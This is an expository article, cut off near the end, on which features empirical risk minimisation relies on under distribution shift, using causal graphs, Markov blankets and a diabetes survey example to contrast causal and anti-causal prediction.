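# Which features empirical risk minimisation relies on under distribution shift, in causal and anti-causal settings

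## Background: risk minimisation, causal graphs and kinds of distribution shift

Machine learning models often lose accuracy on data from a new place, a later year or a different population. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the new data. How much accuracy the model loses depends partly on which features it uses and why they are related to the target, the variable it predicts. A feature may cause the target, result from it, or correlate with it only because the two share a cause.

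*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) includes a diabetes prediction task built from a telephone survey in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention interviews more than 400,000 adults a year. The label, or quantity to predict, is whether the respondent reports a diabetes diagnosis. The training data come from white non-Hispanic respondents and the test data from everyone else. A well-tuned decision-tree model's accuracy fell by about 4.5 percentage points from the first group to the second. An environment (many authors write "domain") is a source of data with its own distribution. Here the environments are groups of respondents, but they could also be states or survey years. In medicine, they are usually hospitals.

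In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted the survey's 25 features by their relation to diabetes. Education and former smoking are among the causes. High blood pressure and high cholesterol are among the effects, because diabetes raises the risk of both. Several features are both causes and effects. For example, obesity promotes diabetes, and insulin treatment promotes weight gain.

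### Empirical risk minimisation

Write $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the label. A loss function $\ell(y, f(x))$ measures how far the prediction $f(x)$ misses the label $y$. The quantity worth making small is the risk, the expected loss over the distribution $p(x,y)$ that generates the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so the practical substitute, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out in its standard form, is the average loss over the $m$ training examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from some class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions, the one for which this average is lowest:

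$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Tree ensembles and neural networks are usually trained by a version of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If the examples come from several environments, ERM pools them and ignores which environment each example came from.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough class of functions, the ideal solution depends only on the loss and on $p$. Under squared loss it is the conditional mean, $E[Y \mid X=x]$. The reason takes one line. For any guess $a$,

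$$E[(Y-a)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x) + \big(E[Y \mid X=x]-a\big)^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $a$. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) adds that this solution is unique, apart from feature values that have probability zero.

Under log loss the model outputs a distribution $q$ over labels and incurs the loss $-\log q(y)$. The best output is the true conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$. The proof in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses the inequality $-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y) \ge -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$, with equality only if $q$ matches $p$. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) states explicitly that the true distribution must be among those the model can express. For a yes-or-no label such as diabetes, predicting the conditional mean is equivalent to predicting the conditional distribution, since the mean of a variable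 that is 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1.

Both ideals are defined in terms of one particular $p$, without reference to cause and effect. The theorems showing that ERM approaches the lowest possible risk assume that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" when this assumption fails.

### Structural causal models

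To say what might change between two environments, one needs a description of how the data arise. A structural causal model provides it as a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. With $C$ for the causes of diabetes in the survey, $Y$ for diabetes and $E$ for its effects, a bare version of the example is:

- the cause equation, $C := f_C(U_C)$
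- the label equation, $Y := f_Y(C, U_Y)$
- the effect equation, $E := f_E(Y, U_E)$

The sign $:=$ marks a one-way assignment. Diabetes gets its value from education, smoking and noise, but solving the second line for $C$ would not show what determines a person's education. The noise terms $U$ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a person's genes in $U_Y$.

The equations define a graph, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. The variables with arrows into $Y$ are its parents, those with arrows from $Y$ are its children, and variables further downstream are descendants. The model usually assumes that the arrows form no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another, so that no hidden variable affects two equations. The bare version is still too simple, because smoking also raises blood pressure by routes other than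 diabetes. A fuller model would include $C$ in the effect equation.

An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the rest as they were. The textbook case sets a variable to a constant, but *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) notes that a new function or a new noise distribution also counts. Suppose every respondent took a drug that brought blood pressure down to normal. The effect equation becomes $E := \text{normal}$, the label equation stays the same, and the number of people with diabetes does not change. By contrast, observing normal blood pressure in an untreated person is evidence that the person does not have diabetes. Prediction relies on such observations, and interventions can make them misleading.

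The paths in a causal graph determine which observations are informative about the label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the three patterns that make up every path. In a chain, $A \to B \to C$, the end points correlate, but $A$ adds nothing about $C$ once $B$ is known. If education affected diabetes only through smoking, a model with full information on smoking would gain nothing from education. In a fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, the end points correlate because they share a cause. Grey hair predicts diabetes because age contributes to both, but it does not predict diabetes among people of the same age. In both patterns, conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path.

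A collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, works the opposite way. Conditioning on $B$, or on a descendant of $B$, opens a path that was closed. Suppose diabetes and a salty diet both raise blood pressure and are otherwise unrelated. Diet then does not help predict diabetes in the whole population, but it does among people with high blood pressure. If either one always produced high blood pressure and nothing else did, a patient with high blood pressure and a low-salt diet would certainly have diabetes, while a patient with a salty diet would be no more likely to have it than anyone in the general population. These rules also determine the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the label.

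### Causal, anti-causal and mixed tasks

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguished the causal setting, where the features cause the label, from the anti-causal setting, where the label causes the features. The anti-causal setting is common in machine learning. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image, and a digit classifier infers the intention from the image. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anti-causal. Prognosis cannot be anti-causal, as Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, because an event that has not happened yet has no symptoms.

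The causal direction depends on how the label was produced, so the same image can belong to either setting. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a dermatologist labels a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "suspicious" by looking at it, an edit could change the label, so the task is causal. If the label is a biopsy result, the task is anti-causal, because editing the photograph would not change the result.

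Many tabular tasks are mixed, meaning that their features include both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) addresses this case explicitly, and the diabetes survey is an example of it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Shifts are usually classified statistically. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$, label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$, and concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. Butler and colleagues use "concept shift" only when $p(x)$ stays fixed. Gardner and colleagues use it for any change in $p(y \mid x)$, which is more useful when several distributions change at once.

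Structural equations tie these names to events in the world. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. A shift can then be a change to a single equation:

- *The cause equation changes.* One state has more former smokers than another, or a clinic starts to see younger patients.
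- *The label equation changes.* In the survey, a screening campaign would do it, since more people with the same education and smoking history would then report a diagnosis. Butler and colleagues give the redefinition of sepsis as a real case: the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, and with them the set of patients who count as having it.
- *The effect equation changes.* If lung cancer screening reaches more people, doctors find tumours earlier, and the typical patient has lost less weight at diagnosis. The disease is the same but its usual sign is weaker.

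The statistical name of each change depends on which features the model has. In the three-equation model of diabetes, the correspondence is as follows.

| Equation that changes | Features are causes only | Features are effects only | Features are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause equation | covariate shift | label shift | covariate shift |
| Label equation | concept shift | label shift | concept shift |
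| Effect equation | no shift | concept shift | concept shift |

The middle column assumes that a change in the causes of diabetes makes it more or less common. A rise in smoking is then covariate shift for a model that uses smoking as a feature, and label shift for a model that uses only blood pressure and cholesterol. The last column also shows the reason for a condition in *Semi-Generative Modelling*. When the features include both causes and effects, covariate shift holds only if the environment does not act directly on the effects.

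The categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, so a change in how common the disease is normally changes $p(y \mid x)$ too. Label shift is therefore normally also concept shift in the wide sense. When more than one name applies, the table gives the more specific one.

Gardner and colleagues hold that almost every real shift mixes all three kinds in unknown proportions, and Butler and colleagues make a similar point about healthcare. Butler and colleagues also warn that describing a shift statistically can hide why a model fails. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the input data have a different distribution. The engineers reweight the training examples to match, a standard correction for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same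 patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the instruments.

### Why an effect can predict better than a cause

It is tempting to think that a cause must be the better guide to the label. A small model from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows otherwise. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ is the label plus noise of variance 1:

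$$X_1 := N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y := X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 := Y + N(0,1)$$

When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best prediction from the cause alone has an expected squared error of 10, the variance of the label's noise, while the best prediction from the effect alone has an error of about 0.95. Using both lowers the error to about 0.91, with least-squares weights of 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the effect.

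The cause contains no information about the noise in the label equation, because that noise is independent of it. The effect depends on $Y$, so it reflects both this noise and everything else that determines $Y$. In the survey, education changes a person's risk of diabetes somewhat, but diabetes depends mostly on $U_Y$, which affects blood pressure through the disease. Effects are not always better predictors than causes, since they have noise of their own. In this model, the cause alone predicts $Y$ better than the effect alone whenever $\sigma^2$ is below one half.

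ERM uses only the strength of these associations. Schölkopf illustrates the symmetry of association with a shopper who buys a laptop and then a rucksack to carry it in. Knowing about either purchase reduces the uncertainty about the other by the same amount, although it was the laptop purchase that led to the rucksack purchase.

### What makes a feature spurious

In the model above, the weight on the effect is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so it rises from 10/11 to 20/21 when $\sigma^2$ changes from 10 to 20 between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call such a relation spurious, meaning that we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A spurious feature is one that does not cause the label and whose statistical relation to the label can change between environments.

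The second half of that definition is incomplete unless it specifies the environments. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that the most common complaint about a spurious correlation was that it fails to generalise, but authors rarely specified the distributions to which it should generalise. Requiring a correlation to hold in every conceivable distribution would make all correlations spurious, since each fails in at least one. A relation can also be stable when neither variable causes the other. For example, the moon affects both the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a forecaster could predict one from the other reasonably well.

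High blood pressure in the diabetes task is spurious under some shifts and stable under others. If doctors in one state treat it more aggressively, the effect equation changes and a normal reading no longer implies the same probability of diabetes. If two states differ only in how many people used to smoke, $p(y \mid c, e)$ is identical in both, and blood pressure is a sound feature for a model that also has smoking. For a model without the causes, the same difference changes $p(y \mid e)$, so whether blood pressure is stable can also depend on which other features the model uses. Nastl and Hardt count health insurance as an effect of diabetes too, because the cost of treatment gives patients a reason to get cover, but where the law insures everyone, the feature is constant and contains no information.

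The relation between a cause and the label can also change. When the label equation shifts, the relation between education and diabetes shifts too, and education would count as spurious if the definition did not exclude causes.

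## What ERM learns from unlimited data: the label's Markov blanket

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM learns the best prediction from all the features, but that prediction depends only on the features in the label's Markov blanket. If the data include every relevant variable and the causal graph has no cycles, the blanket consists of the label's direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the other direct causes of those effects (its spouses).

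### Why the other features drop out

Because the noise terms in the structural equations are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, where $\mathrm{pa}_j$ stands for the parents of $x_j$:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid \mathrm{pa}_Y)\,\prod_j p(x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$$

To find $p(y \mid x)$, hold the features at their observed values and compare this product across the possible values of $y$. A factor that does not contain $y$ is the same for all of them, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The label appears only in its own factor and in those of its children. Writing $s_j$ for the other parents of child $j$, what remains is

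$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid \mathrm{pa}_Y)\,\prod_{j \in \text{children}} p(x_j \mid y, s_j)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid \mathrm{pa}_Y)\,\prod_{j \in \text{children}} p(x_j \mid y', s_j)}$$

Only the label's parents, children and spouses appear on the right-hand side, so $p(y \mid \text{all features}) = p(y \mid \text{blanket})$. The conditional means, which minimise expected squared loss, are therefore equal too.

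In the diabetes example, the first factor predicts diabetes from causes such as smoking. The factor for blood pressure adjusts that prediction according to how likely the observed reading would be with and without diabetes. That likelihood also depends on salt intake, so salt intake enters as a spouse. A prescription for blood pressure tablets would drop out if doctors prescribed based on the reading alone.

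The formula shows that the blanket is enough, but not that every member is necessary. To show necessity, *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2019) assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. Duplicate features can also make the blanket non-unique. For example, the hard-drive data in the same paper include a temperature and an "airflow temperature" that carry the same information. If temperature matters, either one will do, and ERM does not favour one over the other.

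With unlimited data, adding features to the blanket does no harm. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* that every feature set containing the blanket, including the full set, allows the same lowest risk. (A Markov boundary is the smallest Markov blanket.) ERM can therefore train on all the features and still learn a function of the blanket alone.

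### How ERM divides the weight between a cause and an effect

The formula does not show how much each member counts. The model with one cause and one effect from Arjovsky and colleagues does, once the two noise variances have separate names, $a$ for the label's and $b$ for the effect's:

$$Y := X_1 + U_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + U_2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_Y)=a, \quad \mathrm{Var}(U_2)=b$$

The noise is Gaussian with mean zero. Given $X_1$, the only unknown part of $Y$ is $U_Y$. Subtracting the cause from the effect gives $X_2 - X_1 = U_Y + U_2$, which is the unknown part plus an error. The best estimate of $U_Y$ from this sum is the sum times $U_Y$'s share of the variance, $a/(a+b)$. Adding $X_1$ back gives

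$$E[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = X_1 + \frac{a}{a+b}(X_2 - X_1) = \frac{b}{a+b}\,X_1 + \frac{a}{a+b}\,X_2$$

The expected squared error is $ab/(a+b)$, compared with $a$ for the cause alone. With $a = 1$:

| Effect | $b$ | Weight on cause | Weight on effect | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| As noisy as the label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precise | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

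The label equation is the same in every row, and raising $X_1$ by one always raises $Y$ by one. The weight on the cause still falls from 0.9 to 0.1 because it depends on how good the alternative source of information is. The weight is therefore not an estimate of the causal effect.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) works through a version in which each environment shifts the effect by its own amount. In the pooled data, these shifts act as extra noise in the effect. If the shifts have variance $V$ and all the other noise has variance 1, then $b = 1 + V$ and the weight on the effect is $1/(2+V)$.

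### Spouses: useful features that are independent of the label

Now give the effect a second cause, $X_3$, which is independent of $X_1$ and of the noise:

$$X_2 := Y + X_3 + U_2$$

Since $X_2 - X_3 = Y + U_2$, this difference takes the place that $X_2$ had before:

$$E[Y \mid X_1, X_2, X_3] = \frac{b}{a+b}\,X_1 + \frac{a}{a+b}\,X_2 - \frac{a}{a+b}\,X_3$$

The spouse $X_3$ gets a weight of $-a/(a+b)$, equal in magnitude to the weight on the effect $X_2$, although it is independent of $Y$ and would not help predict $Y$ on its own. It helps here because the negative weight subtracts its contribution to $X_2$. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 1/9$ and $X_3$ has variance 8/9. Without $X_3$ as a feature, the total noise variance in the effect is 1, and the model's error is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

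In a medical example from Martin and Haufe (2026), *cc-Shapley*, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate that morning. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of diabetes rise by 0.4 for each unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 for each unit of carbohydrate. At a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is 99.8% for a patient who ate no breakfast and about 1 in 17,000 for one with a carbohydrate intake of 100.

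The negative weight is correct for prediction, but it would be wrong to read it as a health effect, since a large breakfast does not protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe show that Shapley values, a common method of dividing a prediction among its features, also give carbohydrates a negative role here.

Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which one feature is the label plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. By itself, the second feature predicts the label no better than chance, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that lighting and weather could be suppressors in image classification, because they change the picture but are unrelated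 to the class.

Screening features by their individual correlation with the label will therefore discard spouses. Wan and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on simulated data, where they knew the true graph. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, did 10 to 17 percentage points better with the full blanket than with parents and children alone, depending on the number of features.

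### The general formula for linear models

Pfister and colleagues prove a formula for the least-squares weights in any linear structural model without loops. Each weight is the feature's causal coefficient plus a correction. Written out for a single feature $X_j$, it becomes

$$\beta_j = \gamma_j + \frac{a}{1+a\kappa}\left(\frac{c_j}{v_j} \;-\; \sum_k m_{kj}\frac{c_k}{v_k} \;-\; \kappa\,\gamma_j\right), \qquad \kappa = \sum_k \frac{c_k^2}{v_k}$$

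- $\gamma_j$ is the coefficient of $X_j$ in the label equation, and is zero unless $X_j$ is a parent.
- $c_j$ is the coefficient of the label in the equation for $X_j$, and is zero unless $X_j$ is a child.
- $m_{kj}$ is the coefficient of $X_j$ in the equation for $X_k$.
- $v_j$ is the noise variance of $X_j$, and $a$ is still that of the label.

The quantity $\kappa$ measures how precisely the children together reveal the label. In the bracket, the first term is zero unless $X_j$ is a child, the second unless it directly causes a child, and the third unless it is a parent. A feature outside the blanket is none of these, so its weight is zero.

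If a parent has no direct influence on any child, its weight is $\gamma_j/(1+a\kappa)$. The weights of all such parents shrink by the same factor, and each additional child shrinks them further. With $a = 1$ and two effects that each have noise variance 1, the cause and both effects each get a weight of one third. If the label has no children, $\kappa$ is zero and least squares returns the causal coefficients.

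When a parent also acts on a child directly, as smoking does on blood pressure, the parent's weight can even be zero or negative. Let the child be $X_2 := Y + hX_1 + U_2$. The weight on the cause $X_1$ is then $(b - ah)/(a+b)$. With $a = b = 1$ and $h = 2$ it is $-1/2$, although raising $X_1$ raises $Y$. When $h = b/a$, the weight is zero and the parent drops out of the blanket, a coincidence that faithfulness excludes.

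### Squared loss may need only part of the blanket

The blanket preserves the whole distribution of the label, but squared loss depends only on its mean. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set $S$ for which $E[Y \mid S] = E[Y \mid X]$. They prove that it always lies inside the blanket. In their example it is strictly smaller:

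$$Y = f(X_1) + N(0,\, g(X_2)^2)$$

Here $X_2$ affects only the spread of $Y$. Self-employment might affect income this way, if it made earnings more variable without changing the average. The ideal predictor under squared loss does not use $X_2$, but a model that outputs a full distribution under log loss must use it, because the spread of the correct distribution depends on $X_2$.

Xu and colleagues also list binary classification among the tasks that may not need the whole blanket. This looks like a mistake, because the mean of a yes-or-no label determines its distribution, so the two sets are the same. The distinction matters for numerical labels. Other losses have different requirements; under absolute error, for example, the ideal prediction is the conditional median.

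### Finite samples, penalties and models of the wrong form

With limited data, features outside the blanket get non-zero weights by chance. Wan and colleagues give the cost for ordinary least squares with Gaussian features. If the model uses $p$ features that include the blanket, $n$ examples and a label with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its expected error exceeds the lowest possible one by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}$$

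With 1,000 examples, fitting a blanket of 20 features adds estimation error of about 2% of the noise variance, while fitting all 200 features of a table that contains the blanket adds about 25%. Each unnecessary feature adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$.

Features outside the blanket harm other models to different degrees. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples each. They trained six kinds of model on all the features, then on the true blanket alone.

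| Model | Type | Median error reduction from using only the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | linear, penalises large weights | 35% |
| MLP | neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | transformer pre-trained on artificial tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | transformer pre-trained on artificial tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | ensemble of decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | linear, sets many weights to zero | 2% |

XGBoost and LASSO gain little because they already select features during training. For all six models, the gain was small in tables with fewer than 200 features.

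Outside a simulation, the true blanket has to be estimated, and estimating it worked badly. HITON-MB, an algorithm that searches for the blanket with independence tests, missed more than half of the true members at every table size. TabPFN did better with HITON-MB's selection than with all features in at most 5% of tasks. Including an unnecessary feature does less harm as the data grow, but omitting a blanket member loses whatever information the remaining features can't replace, however much data there is. Keeping every feature is therefore often safer, at least when the test data come from the training distribution.

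Regularisation can make a model use features outside the blanket, however much data it has. Suppose $X_0$ causes $X_1$ and $X_1$ causes $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, so $X_0$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. Let both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data, plain least squares gives them weights of 0 and 1. Ridge regression that adds 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to the average loss gives them about 0.23 and 0.73, because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight.

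A model of the wrong form can rely entirely on features outside the blanket. Let $X_1$ be a standard normal variable, $Y := X_1^2$ plus noise, and $X_4 := X_1^2$ plus separate noise of variance 1. The blanket is $X_1$ alone, but $X_1$ has no linear correlation with its own square, so a linear model gives $X_1$ a weight of zero and $X_4$ a weight of 2/3.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this in simulations with 10,000 examples. Five of ten features determined the label through a partly non-linear function, and biased sampling made two of the other five correlate with the label. As that correlation strengthened, every feature-selection method they tried, including least squares, LASSO and tree ensembles, tended to get worse at identifying the right five. Neural networks also depart from the blanket because gradient descent learns some patterns sooner than others.

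### Hidden variables let more features in

The product formula also assumes that the data contain the whole blanket. They rarely do. The diabetes survey, for one, has no genetic data.

In the earlier model with one cause and one effect, suppose the table lacks the cause $X_1$ but has a noisy measurement of it, $P := X_1 + \text{noise}$. If $X_1$ were observed, $P$ would add nothing to the prediction. Without $X_1$, $P$ enters the blanket as a proxy, an observed feature that carries information about an unobserved cause. The part of $X_1$ that $P$ misses acts as extra noise in the label equation, which raises the weight on the effect. When $X_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1, the effect's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the proxy's weight is 0.2.

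Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, states the general rule for models without loops. Draw a double-headed arrow between any two observed variables that share a hidden cause. A variable's district is the variable itself and everything it can reach along double-headed arrows. The label's blanket then has four parts:

- the rest of the label's district
- the parents of everything in that district
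- the districts of the label's children
- the parents of everything in those districts

Suppose the survey asked whether the respondent's mother had diabetes and whether she smoked. Mother and child share genes that the survey does not record, so her diabetes is in the label's district. Her smoking enters the Markov blanket as a parent of that district, because it could also explain her diabetes, which makes her diabetes weaker evidence about the genes. Both features improve the prediction even if neither affects the respondent's health.

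Hidden causes also weaken an argument that Yang and colleagues make about forecasting. They predict hard-drive failures from earlier sensor readings. A failure cannot cause earlier readings, so the label has no children, and they conclude that its blanket contains only direct causes. That conclusion holds if the data include every common cause. But one of the readings counts bad sectors, which are plausibly a symptom of wear that also leads to failure. If no sensor measures the wear, the count belongs to the blanket as a proxy for it, even if bad sectors do not cause failures.

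### The blanket belongs to one distribution

All of these results describe the distribution that produced the training data. The blanket contains effects and spouses as well as causes, and an effect's relation to the label changes whenever the equation that generates the effect changes. In *Learning Causal Representations for Robust Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) nevertheless learn the blanket from a single environment to predict in unseen ones, on the grounds that causal relationships are robust across environments.

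Wan and colleagues assume that the training and test data share one causal graph, which keeps the members of the blanket the same but lets their weights change. In the precise-effect case from the table above, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1/9$, ERM learns weights of 0.1 on the cause and 0.9 on the effect. If the effect becomes noisy in a new environment, with $b = 9$, the graph is unchanged and the blanket is still $X_1$ and $X_2$, but the right weights are now 0.9 on the cause and 0.1 on the effect. The old predictor's squared error rises from 0.1 to 7.3, while the cause alone would still have an error of 1. A feature set meant to carry over to new environments has to be defined with particular changes in mind, as Pfister and colleagues do with the stable blanket, which excludes children whose equations change between environments.

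## Causal and anti-causal prediction: which changes break the learned predictor

An ERM predictor approximates $p(y \mid x)$, or its mean, in the training data. If a new environment has the same $p(y \mid x)$, the ideal predictor is also the same. Whether $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same depends on which structural equation changes and on whether the features are causes or effects of the label.

### Features that cause the label: the causes change

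If a model predicts diabetes from its causes and only the equation that generates those causes changes, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This is covariate shift. A well-specified model (one that can express the true $p(y \mid x)$) needs no correction if it has enough data.

With limited data, the shift has a cost. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, analysed maximum likelihood, which is ERM with log loss. They proved that with $n$ training examples, a well-specified model's loss in the new environment exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount roughly proportional to

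$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_{\text{new}}\, I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much an average example from an environment reveals about the model's parameters. In the worst case, no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor.

For a linear model with one feature and no intercept, the trace is the average of $x^2$ in the new environment divided by its average in the training data. If $x$ follows $N(0,1)$ in training and $N(3,1)$ afterwards, the ratio is 10, so the estimation error is ten times what it would be without the shift. With 1,000 training examples, the error is still about 1% of the noise variance.

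The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. It would do harm in this example because the weights are so uneven that 1,000 weighted examples have an effective sample size below one, by the standard formula.

Weighting becomes useful when the model has the wrong form. Suppose $Y := X^2$ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. $X$ lies between 0 and 2, with 90% of the training examples spread evenly below 1 and the rest spread evenly above it. The new environment reverses these proportions but keeps the same relation between $X$ and $Y$. The best line has a slope of 1.62 in the training data and 2.38 in the new environment, where the training line's mean squared distance from the true curve rises from 0.06 to 0.26. Giving the training examples above 1 a weight of 9 and those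 below it a weight of 1/9 brings the distance back to 0.06. A quadratic model would need no weights. Ge and colleagues proved that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal under certain worst-case misspecifications if the weights are bounded.

Weighting also needs overlap between the two environments. If the training data stop at $X = 1$, there are no examples above 1 to weight. The best-fitting line is then $x - 1/6$, which predicts 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true mean is 4. A quadratic model would still extrapolate correctly, but only because someone chose the right form in advance. Arjovsky and colleagues write that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range that the training environments jointly cover.

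### Features that cause the label: its own mechanism changes

When the label equation changes, as it does after a screening campaign, $p(y \mid x)$ also changes, and more training data from the old environment cannot help. Unlabelled records from after the campaign do not reveal the problem, because they contain the respondents' features but not their labels. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, proved that the excess loss in this case does not go to zero, however many labelled examples there are from the old environment and unlabelled examples from the new one.

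The main way to repair the predictor is to collect labels in the new environment, though part of the old model may still be useful. Suppose $Y := \phi(X)$ plus noise. If only the noise distribution has changed, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a single $\phi$ to both the old and new labelled data. If only $\phi$ has changed, they refit it and keep the old noise distribution. Under squared loss, a change in the noise variance requires no repair, since the conditional mean stays the same.

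A change in the effect equation does not matter to a model that uses only causes.

### Features that the label causes: label shift

Diagnosis from symptoms is the standard anti-causal task. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives two examples from the physical sciences, inferring cosmological parameters from maps of weak gravitational lensing and inferring chemical concentrations from near-infrared spectra.

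For a worked example, let the label be $+1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, with one symptom score $X_1$ that follows $N(1,1)$ in the sick and $N(-1,1)$ in the healthy. If a share $\pi$ of patients is sick, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(Y=1 \mid x_1)}{p(Y=-1 \mid x_1)} = 2x_1 + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When half the patients are sick, the last term is zero and the best classifier predicts sickness for any score above 0. If only 10% are sick, the threshold rises to $\tfrac12 \log 9 \approx 1.10$. The weight on $X_1$ is 2 in both cases because it comes from the effect equation, which has not changed.

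Label shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ for a yes-or-no label by adding the same constant to the log-odds at every $x$, however many features there are. The ranking of patients by risk therefore stays the same, but the probability of sickness at a score of 0.5 falls from 73% to 23%. The old threshold still classifies 84.1% of patients correctly, compared with 93.0% for the new one, but only 37% of the patients it flags are now sick.

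For a numerical label, the weight can change as well. If $X_1 := Y + N(0,1)$ and $Y$ follows $N(0,v)$, the best prediction is $\frac{v}{v+1}X_1$, so the weight on $X_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when $v$ goes from 1 to 9.

The repair requires the new class proportions, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. In the example, the average score is $2\pi - 1$, so an average of $-0.8$ implies that 10% of patients are sick. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies this setting, with labelled data from one population and unlabelled data from another. The method requires that different class proportions produce different feature distributions. If sick and healthy patients had the same distribution of scores, the average would not depend on $\pi$.

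Label shift can increase an uncorrected predictor's risk only by a limited amount. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that the new risk is the old risk with each class's contribution multiplied by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. Here those ratios are 0.2 for the sick and 1.8 for the healthy, so the expected loss can rise by at most 80%.

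### Features that the label causes: the effect equation changes

A change in how the label produces its effects can do far more damage. For example, the patients might have a second symptom score, $X_2$, which follows $N(2,1)$ in the sick and $N(-2,1)$ in the healthy and is independent of $X_1$ given the label. With equal class sizes, the log-odds are $2x_1 + 4x_2$, so ERM predicts sickness when $x_1 + 2x_2$ is positive. In sick patients this sum has mean 5 and variance 5, so the accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt5) \approx 98.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

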